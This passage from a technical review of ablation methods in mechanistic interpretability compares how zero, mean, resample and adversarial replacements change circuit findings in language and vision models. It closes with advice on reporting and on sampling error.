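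Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the mean they used as an average over all units in all layers, whereas mean ablation normally gives each component its own average. Positive and negative values cancel in a pooled average, so it can be close to zero even when many units have typical values far from zero. With a separate mean for each unit, the two ablations might have agreed less well.

None of this affects the study's main finding, that different kinds of grammatical agreement involve overlapping units. That finding comes from comparing which units respond to which errors, without replacing anything. The ablations support only the further claim that the model uses those units.

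### Circuits for one task or for every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes a broader comparison, across six tasks, five models and two methods for finding circuits. Both methods use gradients to approximate the effect of counterfactual ablation. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the counterfactual input and the clean one, while RelP modifies the rules for passing gradients back through the network. A task's circuit consists of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples.

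The mean came from the task's counterfactual inputs, averaged separately at each token position. In the next table, *necessity* is the accuracy lost by ablating the set minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

| Circuit | Method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
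| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion holds in every column. Ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks harms performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit, while circuits of individual neurons are much more task-specific. The means were real alternatives to zero here, so the agreement is stronger evidence than it is in the grammar study.

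The circuit-finding method mattered far more than the ablation. Changing the method moved the necessity of the larger components by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for changing the ablation. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Some finer comparisons did change. For neurons, RelP has very slightly higher necessity than EAP-IG under zero ablation but lower necessity under mean ablation, so which method looks better depends on the ablation. Small gaps in individual models also changed sign. The gap for RelP's larger components went from −1.0 to 3.5 in Qwen3-4B and from 1.1 to −0.3 in the instruction-tuned Llama. These changes don't matter for a claim that the gap is close to zero, but its sign isn't meaningful.

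Differences between models also shrank under mean ablation. Across the two Llama and two Gemma models, the gap for EAP-IG's neuron circuits ranged from 19.9 to 31.4 under zero ablation, but only from 32.2 to 35.6 under mean ablation. The order of the models stayed the same, but a researcher who used zero ablation would have had much more reason to ask why the base Llama's circuits were less specific.

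### Six replacements for one activation

Guo and colleagues compared the widest range of replacements, though mainly for two components of GPT-2 small. They measured an effect by the average squared change in the logit difference Y, scaled by how much Y varies between prompts:

effect = E[ (Y − Y after replacement)² ] / (2 × variance of Y)

Squaring removes the sign of each change, so harmful and helpful changes both count. All the replacements were made at the last token of a factual prompt such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The zero-ablation figures below are the swap effects minus the published contrasts for the same prompts.

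| Replacement | First MLP block | Tenth attention block | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 | About 9 |
| Mean over factual prompts | 0.103 | 0.027 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 | 3.1 |
| Activation from a similar factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
| Activation from a random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 | 4.2 |
| Activation from an IOI prompt | 0.196 | 0.083 | 2.4 |

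The first MLP block has a larger effect than the attention block in every row, so this ordering is robust. But the size of the effect varies between replacements, by a factor of 2.6 for the MLP block and about nine for the attention block.

Guo and colleagues sorted pairs of prompts by whether they shared a subject or a relation, such as "is a citizen of". When the pairs shared neither, swapping had an effect of 0.214 for the MLP block and 0.067 for the attention block. A shared relation nearly removed this difference, because the MLP block's effect fell to 0.081 while the attention block's barely changed. With a shared subject, the attention block's effect fell to 0.014, but the MLP block's was still 0.172. The MLP block therefore seems to carry information about the relation and the attention block information about the subject, but a single set of reference inputs would have shown only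 one of these.

### A sign that could hardly change

Guo and colleagues interpret each component by subtracting its zero-ablation effect from its swap effect. If the difference is positive, wrong content does more harm than no content, and they classify the component as a channel for content. If it is negative, zeroing the component does more harm than swapping its content, and they classify it as a *substrate* that later computation needs regardless of the prompt.

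To check whether the contrast depends on zero ablation, they used mean ablation instead. The contrast stayed positive for both components, falling from 0.092 to 0.067 for the MLP block and from 0.029 to 0.011 for the attention block. They report that the signs also held for the main components on IOI and a copying task.

Mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation to both components, so the paper is wrong to attribute the smaller contrasts to mean ablation being gentler. A gentler ablation would also have made the contrasts larger, because each contrast subtracts the ablation effect.

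The positive sign also follows almost automatically from the arithmetic. Suppose a component adds m + v to the logit difference, where m is the same on every prompt and v varies around zero with variance V. If the later layers respond linearly, an approximation also used in Guo and colleagues' proofs, the average squared changes are as follows.

| Replacement | What changes | Average squared change |
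|---|---|---|
| Swap with an unrelated prompt | v becomes another prompt's v | 2V |
| Mean | v becomes 0 | V |
| Zero | m and v both become 0 | V + m² |

The swap effect minus the zero effect is V − m², which can be positive or negative, so it can separate content from substrate. The swap effect minus the mean effect is 2V − V = V, which can't be negative. Comparison with mean ablation therefore can't confirm that a component is a content channel, because in this approximation every component whose output varies has a larger swap effect than mean effect.

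The measurements fit this fairly well. Halving the random-prompt effects in the table gives 0.101 and 0.024, and the mean-ablation effects are 0.103 and 0.027. The match is partly luck, because a second run with random prompts gave an effect of only 0.167 for the MLP block. A harder test would use a component with a negative contrast under zero ablation, such as the same MLP block on IOI (−0.122).

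### Rankings

Guo and colleagues claim that the first MLP block ranks first among GPT-2 small's 24 blocks for factual recall under swapping, and only ninth under zero ablation. In their appendix, however, they describe the same block as first under zero ablation too.

Both statements could be true if the rankings use different measures. In a separate test, the zero-ablation ranking uses the average fall in the logit difference, where increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. The formula above squares the changes first, so they don't cancel. If the main comparison also used the average fall, some or all of the move from ninth to first comes from the measure rather than the replacement.

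Guo and colleagues ran that separate test to find out which ranking is more useful for pruning. They kept the top-ranked blocks and zeroed the others at the last token. The full model chose the correct answer 91.2% of the time.

| Blocks kept | Ranked by swapping | Ranked by zero ablation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% |

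With two blocks, the swap ranking was clearly better, and zero ablation did slightly worse than chance. With four or eight, the two rankings were about equally accurate, although the swap ranking preserved more of the logit difference. Zero ablation didn't win even though the test itself consists of zeroing blocks. A possible reason is that its ranking comes from removing one block while the other 23 work normally, so self-repair can hide that block's contribution.

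Gong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by ranking heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed. This method scored 94.1% at identifying backup heads, compared with 60.3% for zero-ablating each head in the intact network and 75.8% for measuring each head's effect only after the name movers are removed.

Subtracting the effect in the intact network also removes any damage that the replacement does equally in both states. If zeroing a head removes a constant that later layers rely on, and the damage is the same with or without the name movers, it cancels out of the score. An error that depends on the name movers would remain. The method wasn't very sensitive to how Gong and colleagues measured the change in the output, either. It scored 90.5% with ordinary squared distance instead of a measure weighted by the model's own probabilities, and a gradient approximation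 of the same contrast reached 93.8%.

Only eight of the 141 candidate heads are backups, so a high score of this kind still leaves false positives. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking, was 0.557 for the increase and 0.098 for the best gradient score from the intact network.

### Zero ablation as complete removal

In *Thinking Sparks!*, whether the experiment could distinguish the reasoning heads from the comparison heads depended on the choice of ablation. Mean ablation failed to separate them in a pilot, so the paper switched to zero ablation and justified it as a test of complete removal.

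A good argument for zero ablation is that it removes a head's entire output, whereas mean ablation leaves the constant part in place. Unlike other replacements, zeroing a block's output is also arithmetically the same as deleting the block, as Guo and colleagues point out, so zero ablation is the right way to test whether a pruned model still works.

But removing a head's entire output is different from removing only its information. If later layers rely on a constant from the head, zero ablation measures how much they depend on that constant, which may have little to do with reasoning. A large drop would then show that the model depends on the head without showing why.

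The failed pilot is also ambiguous. Poorly matched means could have done damage whichever head they replaced, which would justify the switch. Or the marked heads may be no more important than the comparison heads, apart from their constant outputs. Switching to a method that separates the two groups doesn't show which explanation is right. It also makes the separation weaker evidence, because a method that failed to separate them would have been less likely to appear in the main results.

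### Benchmarks with a fixed counterfactual

The MIB benchmark supplies counterfactual inputs with its tasks and tests all circuits by counterfactual ablation, regardless of which ablation was used to find them. This makes the circuits' scores comparable, because a difference between two scores can't come from a difference in the test.

The benchmark's fixed inputs also determine which circuits can score well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes the counterfactuals for four of its tasks from MIB. For IOI, the counterfactual swaps the two names' roles, which changes the correct answer but not the template. For the three multiple-choice tasks, it reorders the options but doesn't change the question. In one of these tasks, which consists of difficult science questions, reordering the options changes which letter is correct but not the scientific fact that makes it correct. Components that retrieve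 the fact carry much the same information in both prompts, so a circuit could omit them and still receive that information from the counterfactual run.

A method's rank on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's intervention distribution. For example, circuits found with counterfactual ablation lost their lead on MIB's network with a known circuit, where scoring involves no replacement. Tuning a method to the benchmark's fixed counterfactuals may improve its fit to them without improving its ability to find mechanisms in general.

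### Why agreement is weak evidence

All four studies in the first table put their mean-ablation results in an appendix, and all four concluded that their findings held. This pattern is likely even if findings often fail under a second ablation, because researchers whose results disappear may change the method, as *Thinking Sparks!* did openly, or drop the comparison. Published comparisons therefore probably overstate how often results survive. They also tend to cover a convenient part of the study, such as the five math heads but not the universal ones.

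Two ablations can also differ greatly in effect even when their results are highly correlated. If mean ablation did exactly twice as much damage as zero ablation on every task, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation for the selected components leaves out the controls, where the largest change in the grammar study occurred.

Even if zero and mean ablation agree exactly, both may be wrong in the same way, because each holds a component at a single constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation all gave the same loss in the earlier threshold example, and it was twice the loss of the best constant.

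Evidence that doesn't involve a replacement is more independent than a third or fourth ablation. For two of the math heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues could point to an earlier analysis of arithmetic in the same model, in which one head tended to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Those attention patterns are visible in an ordinary run, so they support the heads' role in mathematics without relying on any choice of replacement.

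## Control perturbations and worst-case replacements

Even when several ablation methods agree, researchers can draw two kinds of wrong conclusion from them. They may call a component important when any disturbance of the same size at the same place would have done as much damage. Control perturbations address this by disturbing that place with different content. Researchers may also dismiss everything outside a circuit because one convenient replacement for it did no harm, so worst-case methods search for the replacement that does the most damage.

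### A scrambled copy of the ablation

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied an image classifier with two kinds of block. Its attention blocks resemble those in a language model, while its *Mamba* blocks pass information along a sequence of image patches through a running summary. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six of each and correctly classifies 82.19% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

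Mean-ablating a block with output x, using the average over 256 reference images, is equivalent to adding a perturbation to the residual stream:

Δ = average − x

A *size-matched null* adds a scrambled version of Δ instead. The *shuffled* null puts the coordinates of Δ in a random order, the same for every image and patch. The *sign-flip* null reverses the sign of about half the coordinates, chosen at random. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), shuffling might give (0, 2, 3, −1) and sign-flipping might give (−3, −1, 0, −2). All three vectors have the same length and enter the network at the same place, but only the original removes what the block computed.

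The *content effect* compares the results:

content effect = accuracy under the null − accuracy under mean ablation

If mean ablation lowers accuracy by 3 points and the null lowers it by 1, the content effect is +2 points. Kousar and Zia averaged the shuffled null over ten random orders because the result from a single order can be misleading. For one block in another model, the first order gave a content effect of +1.65 points, but the average over ten orders was +0.32.

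### A block that looks important

Ablating L2B4, the first attention block in its stage of MambaVision-T, causes a drop of 1.13 points, the largest of any block, so it would rank as the most important block in a standard analysis. The shuffled null causes a larger drop of 1.29 points, and the sign-flip null a drop of 1.35. The content effect under shuffling is therefore −0.16 points, which isn't significant after correcting for tests on 12 blocks.

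Much of the damage comes from the perturbation's size and location. L2B4 receives the largest perturbation of any block, about 30% of the length of the residual stream. Some positions are also more fragile than others. At a perturbation of about 19%, mean ablation causes a drop of 0.58 points at one attention block and only 0.08 at one Mamba block. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether block type or depth explains this difference, because the Mamba blocks always come first within a stage.

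The other blocks behave similarly. The content effect averages −0.016 points across all 12, and only one block does significantly more damage than its shuffled null (0.23 points against 0.04).

Resample ablation would not have exposed the problem. It ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. It also did slightly more damage, as would be expected if the position were fragile, because replacing an activation with one from another image typically moves it about √2 times as far as replacing it with the mean.

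### Networks where content matters

Kousar and Zia repeated the test on Swin-T and DeiT-Small, two image classifiers with attention but no Mamba blocks, because a control is useful only if its results can differ from those of the real ablation. The table gives effects in points of accuracy.

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from one block | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
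| Blocks with a significant content effect, out of 12 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Largest positive content effect | +0.19 | +1.01 | +4.22 |
| Largest negative content effect | −0.16 | −1.25 | −8.75 |
| Average content effect | −0.016 | +0.071 | −0.108 |
| Content share | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

In DeiT-Small's second layer, mean ablation lowers performance by 9.66 points and the shuffled null lowers it by 5.44, so the test can detect content. The averages are close to zero in all three networks because positive and negative effects cancel, so MambaVision's small average is hard to interpret without the results for individual blocks.

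The *content share* is the typical size of the content effects divided by the typical size of the damage, corrected for sampling noise. MambaVision-T has a content share similar to Swin-T's. Its content effects are small largely because removing any one of its blocks does little damage.

DeiT-Small's high share depends heavily on its first layer, which supplies about three quarters of the sum of squared content effects. Without that layer, the share would be about 0.46. Mean ablation of the layer lowers performance by only 1.36 points, while the shuffled null lowers it by 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small, and this layer evidently tolerates a shift towards the average much better than a scrambled one. The difference is a real effect of direction, but it doesn't show that losing the layer's content does much damage.

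### What the block does with its neighbours

L2B4 may still compute something useful despite its result. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together causes a drop of 20.58 points, almost seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffling the six perturbations independently causes a drop of only 4.22 points.

However, independent shuffling isn't quite a fair control for a group of blocks, because perturbations that point in the same direction add up in the residual stream, and shuffling them separately destroys that alignment. Kousar and Zia therefore also shuffled all the blocks in a stage using one shared order. Performance then fell by 7.81 points, which was more than with independent shuffling but still far less than with the real ablation. The attention blocks together carry content that the single-block tests don't detect.

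The evidence is weaker for pairs. Among the four pairs with the strongest interactions, shared shuffling reproduced most of the extra damage, and only the pair of L2B4 and its immediate neighbour clearly exceeded it, by 0.84 points.

### The control depends on the reference inputs too

A size-matched null scrambles the ablation's perturbation, so it depends on the same reference inputs as the ablation. Kousar and Zia tested this dependence by enlarging the images from 224 to 384 pixels. The content effect, averaged over blocks, was +0.23 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.33) with means recomputed at 384 pixels and −0.005 points (−0.10 to 0.09) with means from the 224-pixel images.

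The old means add a second component to the perturbation:

old mean − x = (old mean − new mean) + (new mean − x)

The first term is the same for every image, whatever the block computed. It enlarges both the real and the scrambled perturbations, which can hide the difference between them. A researcher who reused the old means would have concluded that content didn't matter. MambaVision wasn't trained at 384 pixels, so the +0.23 may not describe how it normally operates, but the comparison changes only the reference inputs.

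The same concern applies to the study's tests on corrupted images, which used means from clean images. With added noise, the content effect was +4.07 points for one Mamba block and −4.02 for L2B4. Some of each effect may come from the mismatched means.

### Comparing heads with other heads

Many studies ablate randomly chosen components as a control, which is simpler than scrambling a perturbation. The result depends on what the random set has in common with the original set. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that ablating equal numbers of features can remove very different amounts of activation, so it adds random features until the vector they remove is about as long as the one the original set removes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) ablates random sets of neurons and finds that a few do exceptional damage because they include neurons the network depends on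 heavily. A control that uses only a handful of random sets could miss these.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied random controls to zero ablation in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated list of four random words, producing "w4" after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3". Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the correct word, and another 100 to test them.

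| Heads removed | Average fall in log-probability on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of 1,000 random draws matched the selected heads under either control. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data (correlation 0.974).

That stability makes the comparison with random heads easy to pass. There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, so if the top five on one half of the data remain near the top on the other, 1,000 random draws will almost never match them. The result shows that the ranking isn't a fluke of the examples used to select the heads, but not why removing them does damage. Neither control matches the size of the perturbation, so a head that writes an unusually large vector could pass both.

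Huang also tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The selected heads' advantage on copying was 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.078). In a larger run the advantage shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). A smaller model, DistilGPT2, showed a clear difference. GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, so a task it can perform would make a better comparison. Huang used only zero ablation, and acknowledges that some of the damage could come from activations that never occurred in training.

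### Implementation errors

Huang began by auditing existing code that was supposed to zero one head at a time. In GPT-2, an attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 values and multiplies it by a matrix to get the block's output. Each head occupies 64 of those values before the multiplication, but afterwards every value can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The code zeroed 64 values after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution.

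The faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated effects across the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057), and they shared none of their top five heads. The two versions changed different parts of the network, so their disagreement does not show extreme sensitivity to the choice of ablation. No choice of reference inputs would have fixed the faulty version.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) checks its code by replacing activations with themselves, which should leave the output unchanged. Kousar and Zia ran a similar check. This kind of check detects code that accidentally disturbs the network, but it would have missed the error Huang found, because replacing the wrong 64 values with themselves also changes nothing. Huang's tests confirm that the code zeroes the intended head's values before the multiplication and leaves the others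 alone.

### Inputs on which a circuit fails

Control perturbations matter when an ablation does damage. When ablating everything outside a circuit does little damage, the concern is instead that a different input or replacement would have done more. For example, the IOI circuit's published score of 87% is an average, so the circuit may do worse on some inputs.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases in the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. They paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 reference inputs, giving a million pairs per task. For each pair, they resample-ablated every connection outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output. They also ran a *matched* version in which the reference input kept certain details of the clean one. For IOI, these were the place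 and the object being given.

| Task | Any pair: average | Any pair: largest | Matched: average | Matched: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching cut the average divergence on IOI almost ninefold, so most of the divergence came from the choice of reference inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the stricter version on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI doesn't involve the place or the object. But their measure covers the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues scored only the two names. In the worst unmatched case, the full model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". The circuit seriously fails to reproduce the model's output there, but it may still prefer the correct name over the other one.

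The matched failures are harder to excuse. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob". The reference sentence also contains a Jacob, so the replacement may have inserted the wrong name. In another, Brandon and Rachel are in a garden and Rachel gives someone a kiss. The circuit answers "Rachel". The reference sentence is about Rebecca, Gregory and Aaron, so the replacement couldn't have supplied that name. The circuit failed to suppress the repeated name, and this suppression is central to the published explanation of how the circuit works.

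For Docstring, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs used the same reference input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. This is spoofing, but it also shows that connections outside the circuit can carry a parameter name strongly enough to change the answer. Greater-Than performed best, since the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer even in its ten worst unmatched cases.

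Random sampling can estimate how bad the tail is. With 1,282 independent pairs, the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. The million pairs reuse the same 2,000 inputs, so they provide much less certainty than a million independent pairs would. Sampling also can't rule out a worse pair that wasn't sampled. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses formal verification to check whether a circuit is *patching-robust*, meaning that it stays within a set tolerance of the full model for every replacement that a continuous range of inputs could produce. Any guarantee covers only the range that the researcher specifies.

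### Ablations that cancel

Varying the replacement values isn't always enough, because removing all the omitted parts together can conceal their effects. For example, the kept part of a network might contribute 1 to the output, while two omitted parts, A and B, contribute +5 and −5, which cancel out.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Present | −4 |
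| Present | Removed | 6 |

Removing A or B alone shows that each one matters. A standard circuit test gives the opposite result because it compares only the first two rows.

A search for small circuits can exploit such cancellations. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The original paper trained models with most weights set to zero, then pruned them using mean ablation to find circuits. Drori used zero ablation instead because it usually gave smaller circuits for the same loss, although one commenter had generally found the opposite.

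Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is" and the same sentence about Rita should continue with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, which continues with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but pruning still produced a mechanism for something the model doesn't do.

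Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned only on sentences about one male and one female character, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this shortcut and failed when both characters had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender sentences, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut.

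In the discussion below Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suggested cancellation as an explanation. In a large network, a search can choose which important nodes to remove so that the combined effect gives almost any desired answer. The researcher proposed letting an adversary decide which of the nodes omitted from the circuit to remove and which to leave in place, so that a circuit that depends on an exact cancellation would fail.

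Cancellation may not be the only cause. The final normalisation step, which also contributes to self-repair, magnifies a pruned circuit's output. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved results on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another. Drori thinks in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

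Drori cited work in which masking made networks with random weights perform vision tasks. One reader doubted that finding a circuit by search counts against it, and compared the masking result to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well. The reader argued that circuits can have a real function even if a long enough search would also find usable ones by chance. The reply, which the reader accepted, was that lottery-ticket subnetworks are trained, while the masked networks performed the task without any training. If selection alone can create the behaviour, a selected circuit's good performance is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

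### Random and adversarial masks

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a method that includes testing many different removals. The method is a form of *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model as a sum of simple matrices called *subcomponents*. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

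A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each position, as a value g between 0 and 1. A mask then multiplies the subcomponent:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any value from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the test may remove the subcomponent fully, partly or not at all. The output should stay about the same for every combination of r values.

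Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues train on two kinds of sample. *Random* masks draw each r uniformly between 0 and 1. *Adversarial* masks start from some set of r values and use gradient ascent to push the output as far as possible from the original. By contrast, Li and Janson's optimal ablation minimises the damage.

Partial removal can expose a bad decomposition that full removal misses. For example, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training example, each built to reproduce the model's output on that example and marked unnecessary on all others. Removing every part marked unnecessary would always give the right answer, even though the decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Removing only some of them would make it fail, because the parts left in interfere with the answer.

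Bushnaq and colleagues point out that working on parameters avoids having to choose a baseline for activations. But a mask of 0 sets the subcomponent's contribution to zero, which is also a choice. A part that supplies the same constant on every input would therefore count as necessary, as it would under zero ablation.

### When the adversary is too strong

Random masks can make a decomposition look better than it is. With them, the decomposed model's prediction loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Masks chosen adversarially by gradient ascent did far more damage, with a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts could therefore change the output completely.

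This doesn't prove that the decomposition is wrong, because a strong enough adversary can also break a correct one. Networks can hold more circuits than they have neurons by letting the circuits overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, describes how this creates "interference weights", connections in the network that are essentially noise. Each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output, but most of it normally cancels.

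Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute either +0.01 or −0.01, in equal numbers, so their total is 0. Removing a random half typically leaves a total of about +0.5 or −0.5. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of +50. The network wasn't using any of these circuits to compute its answer, but a worst-case test would reject every explanation that left them out.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary. In evaluation, it must choose one set of r values for a whole batch of 128 text sequences, so it can't tune them to the noise in a single sequence. It can still easily exploit a flaw that affects many inputs. The commenter on Drori's post recommended the same restriction for pruning circuits.

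Even with this restriction, the result depends heavily on the number of steps, much as noise ablation depends on σ. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a better decomposition could withstand more steps, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand. They suggest basing that standard on the ablations researchers would want to perform. For example, someone might remove the parts a model needs only for biology, and the model should then behave normally on other subjects. A mask chosen for that purpose is very unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text, but it could easily expose a part that the decomposition had wrongly marked as unnecessary for that text.

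## How to test and report the sensitivity

Different claims need different intervention distributions. A researcher who writes down the claim before running any ablation can choose one distribution to test it directly and one or two others to check how far the result extends.

### Matching the distribution to the claim

| Claim | Suitable replacement | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
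| The model can't do the task once the component is gone | Zero | Whether the component carries any information about the input |
| The model needs input-specific information from the component | Mean, resample or optimal ablation, over reference inputs that vary this information | Which part of the information matters |
| The component carries one particular variable | Counterfactual, with pairs that differ only in that variable | The role of anything both inputs share |

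A head that adds the same vector on every prompt can support the claim in the top row and fail the other two.

Counterfactual ablation needs the most thought, because the pair of prompts determines which variable it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Replacing its activations with those from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model stores the language of the prompt. Ending one prompt with "the city of" and the other with "the country of" shows what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls. They also list variations on the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

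| Names in the counterfactual sentence | What the swap traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | Its value only, because the answer is still the second name |
| John and Mary … Alice | Components that depend on a name being repeated |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to explore a model and a wide range of changes to confirm a finished circuit. A narrow change shows what each component tracks. Denoising tends to detect few components and noising tends to detect many, and a narrow change makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. To confirm a circuit, the prompts should change every variable in the hypothesis. A narrow pair isn't enough because it can hide components, as swapping the two IOI names hides the induction heads.

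The metric also has to fit the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can give a false positive in denoising. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. You can detect this by checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately.

Some claims need an additional test. A size-matched null helps test whether a component's content matters, a worst-case search helps test whether the rest of the network is irrelevant, and clamping the later layers helps test whether the intervention used a normal pathway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also recommends held-out families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

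### What to report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed. For activation patching, the paper recommends using several prompt distributions and tracking how the outcome varies.

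Another group needs the following details to repeat an ablation. The list adds to six choices that Miller and colleagues use to define an ablation method.

| Item | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Target | The components or connections, and whether the experiment replaces the circuit or everything outside it |
| Reference inputs | The inputs or the code that generates them, their number, and any overlap with the test inputs |
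| Replacement rule | Zero, mean, resample and so on, with the noise level or fitting procedure if there is one |
| Pairing rule | What differs between a clean input and its reference input, and what they share |
| Token positions | Where the replacement happens, and whether means are separate for each position or template |
| Draws | The number per clean input, and whether all clean inputs use the same ones |
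| Seeds | For generating prompts, drawing replacements and fitting constants |
| Direction | Noising or denoising |
| Metric | The exact formula, including any scaling or clipping |
| Averaging | Whether percentages come before or after averaging over prompts |

What counts as a good score depends on both the direction and the target of the intervention. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing a circuit's clean activations should destroy performance, while replacing everything outside the circuit should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should recover performance, and restoring everything else should not.

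A report that gives percentages should also give the unscaled values. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) scored circuits by how far the recovered share of the model's behaviour was from 1. For one prompt, the error was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to about 80 with more edges. Such extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's behaviour, the divisor, was close to zero. The unscaled gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

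They conclude that variation between prompts is largely harmless. That is plausible for the extreme IOI scores that Miller and colleagues found, but less clearly plausible for the wide spread of scores among ordinary prompts.

Researchers should also report results for each sentence template separately. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of subject-verb agreement templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. An average over both groups may not describe either one, and it changes with the proportion of each in the dataset.

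### Sampling error

Two intervention distributions can give different results because they measure different things or because each measurement used a limited sample. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not remove a real difference.

McGrath and colleagues took replacement activations from 15 alternative prompts. On average, resample ablation brought the replaced layer's direct effect close to zero, but the effect varied substantially between replacements. They concluded that the method needs a reasonably large sample.

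Suppose 15 independent draws for one clean prompt give effects with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of their average is

0.6 / √15 ≈ 0.15

and a 95% interval extends about 0.33 on either side. At this precision, a researcher can't rank two heads whose effects differ by 0.1. Halving the standard error would take 60 draws.

Most studies average over many clean inputs as well. With n inputs and m fresh draws for each,

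standard error² = (variance between inputs) / n + (variance between draws) / (n × m)

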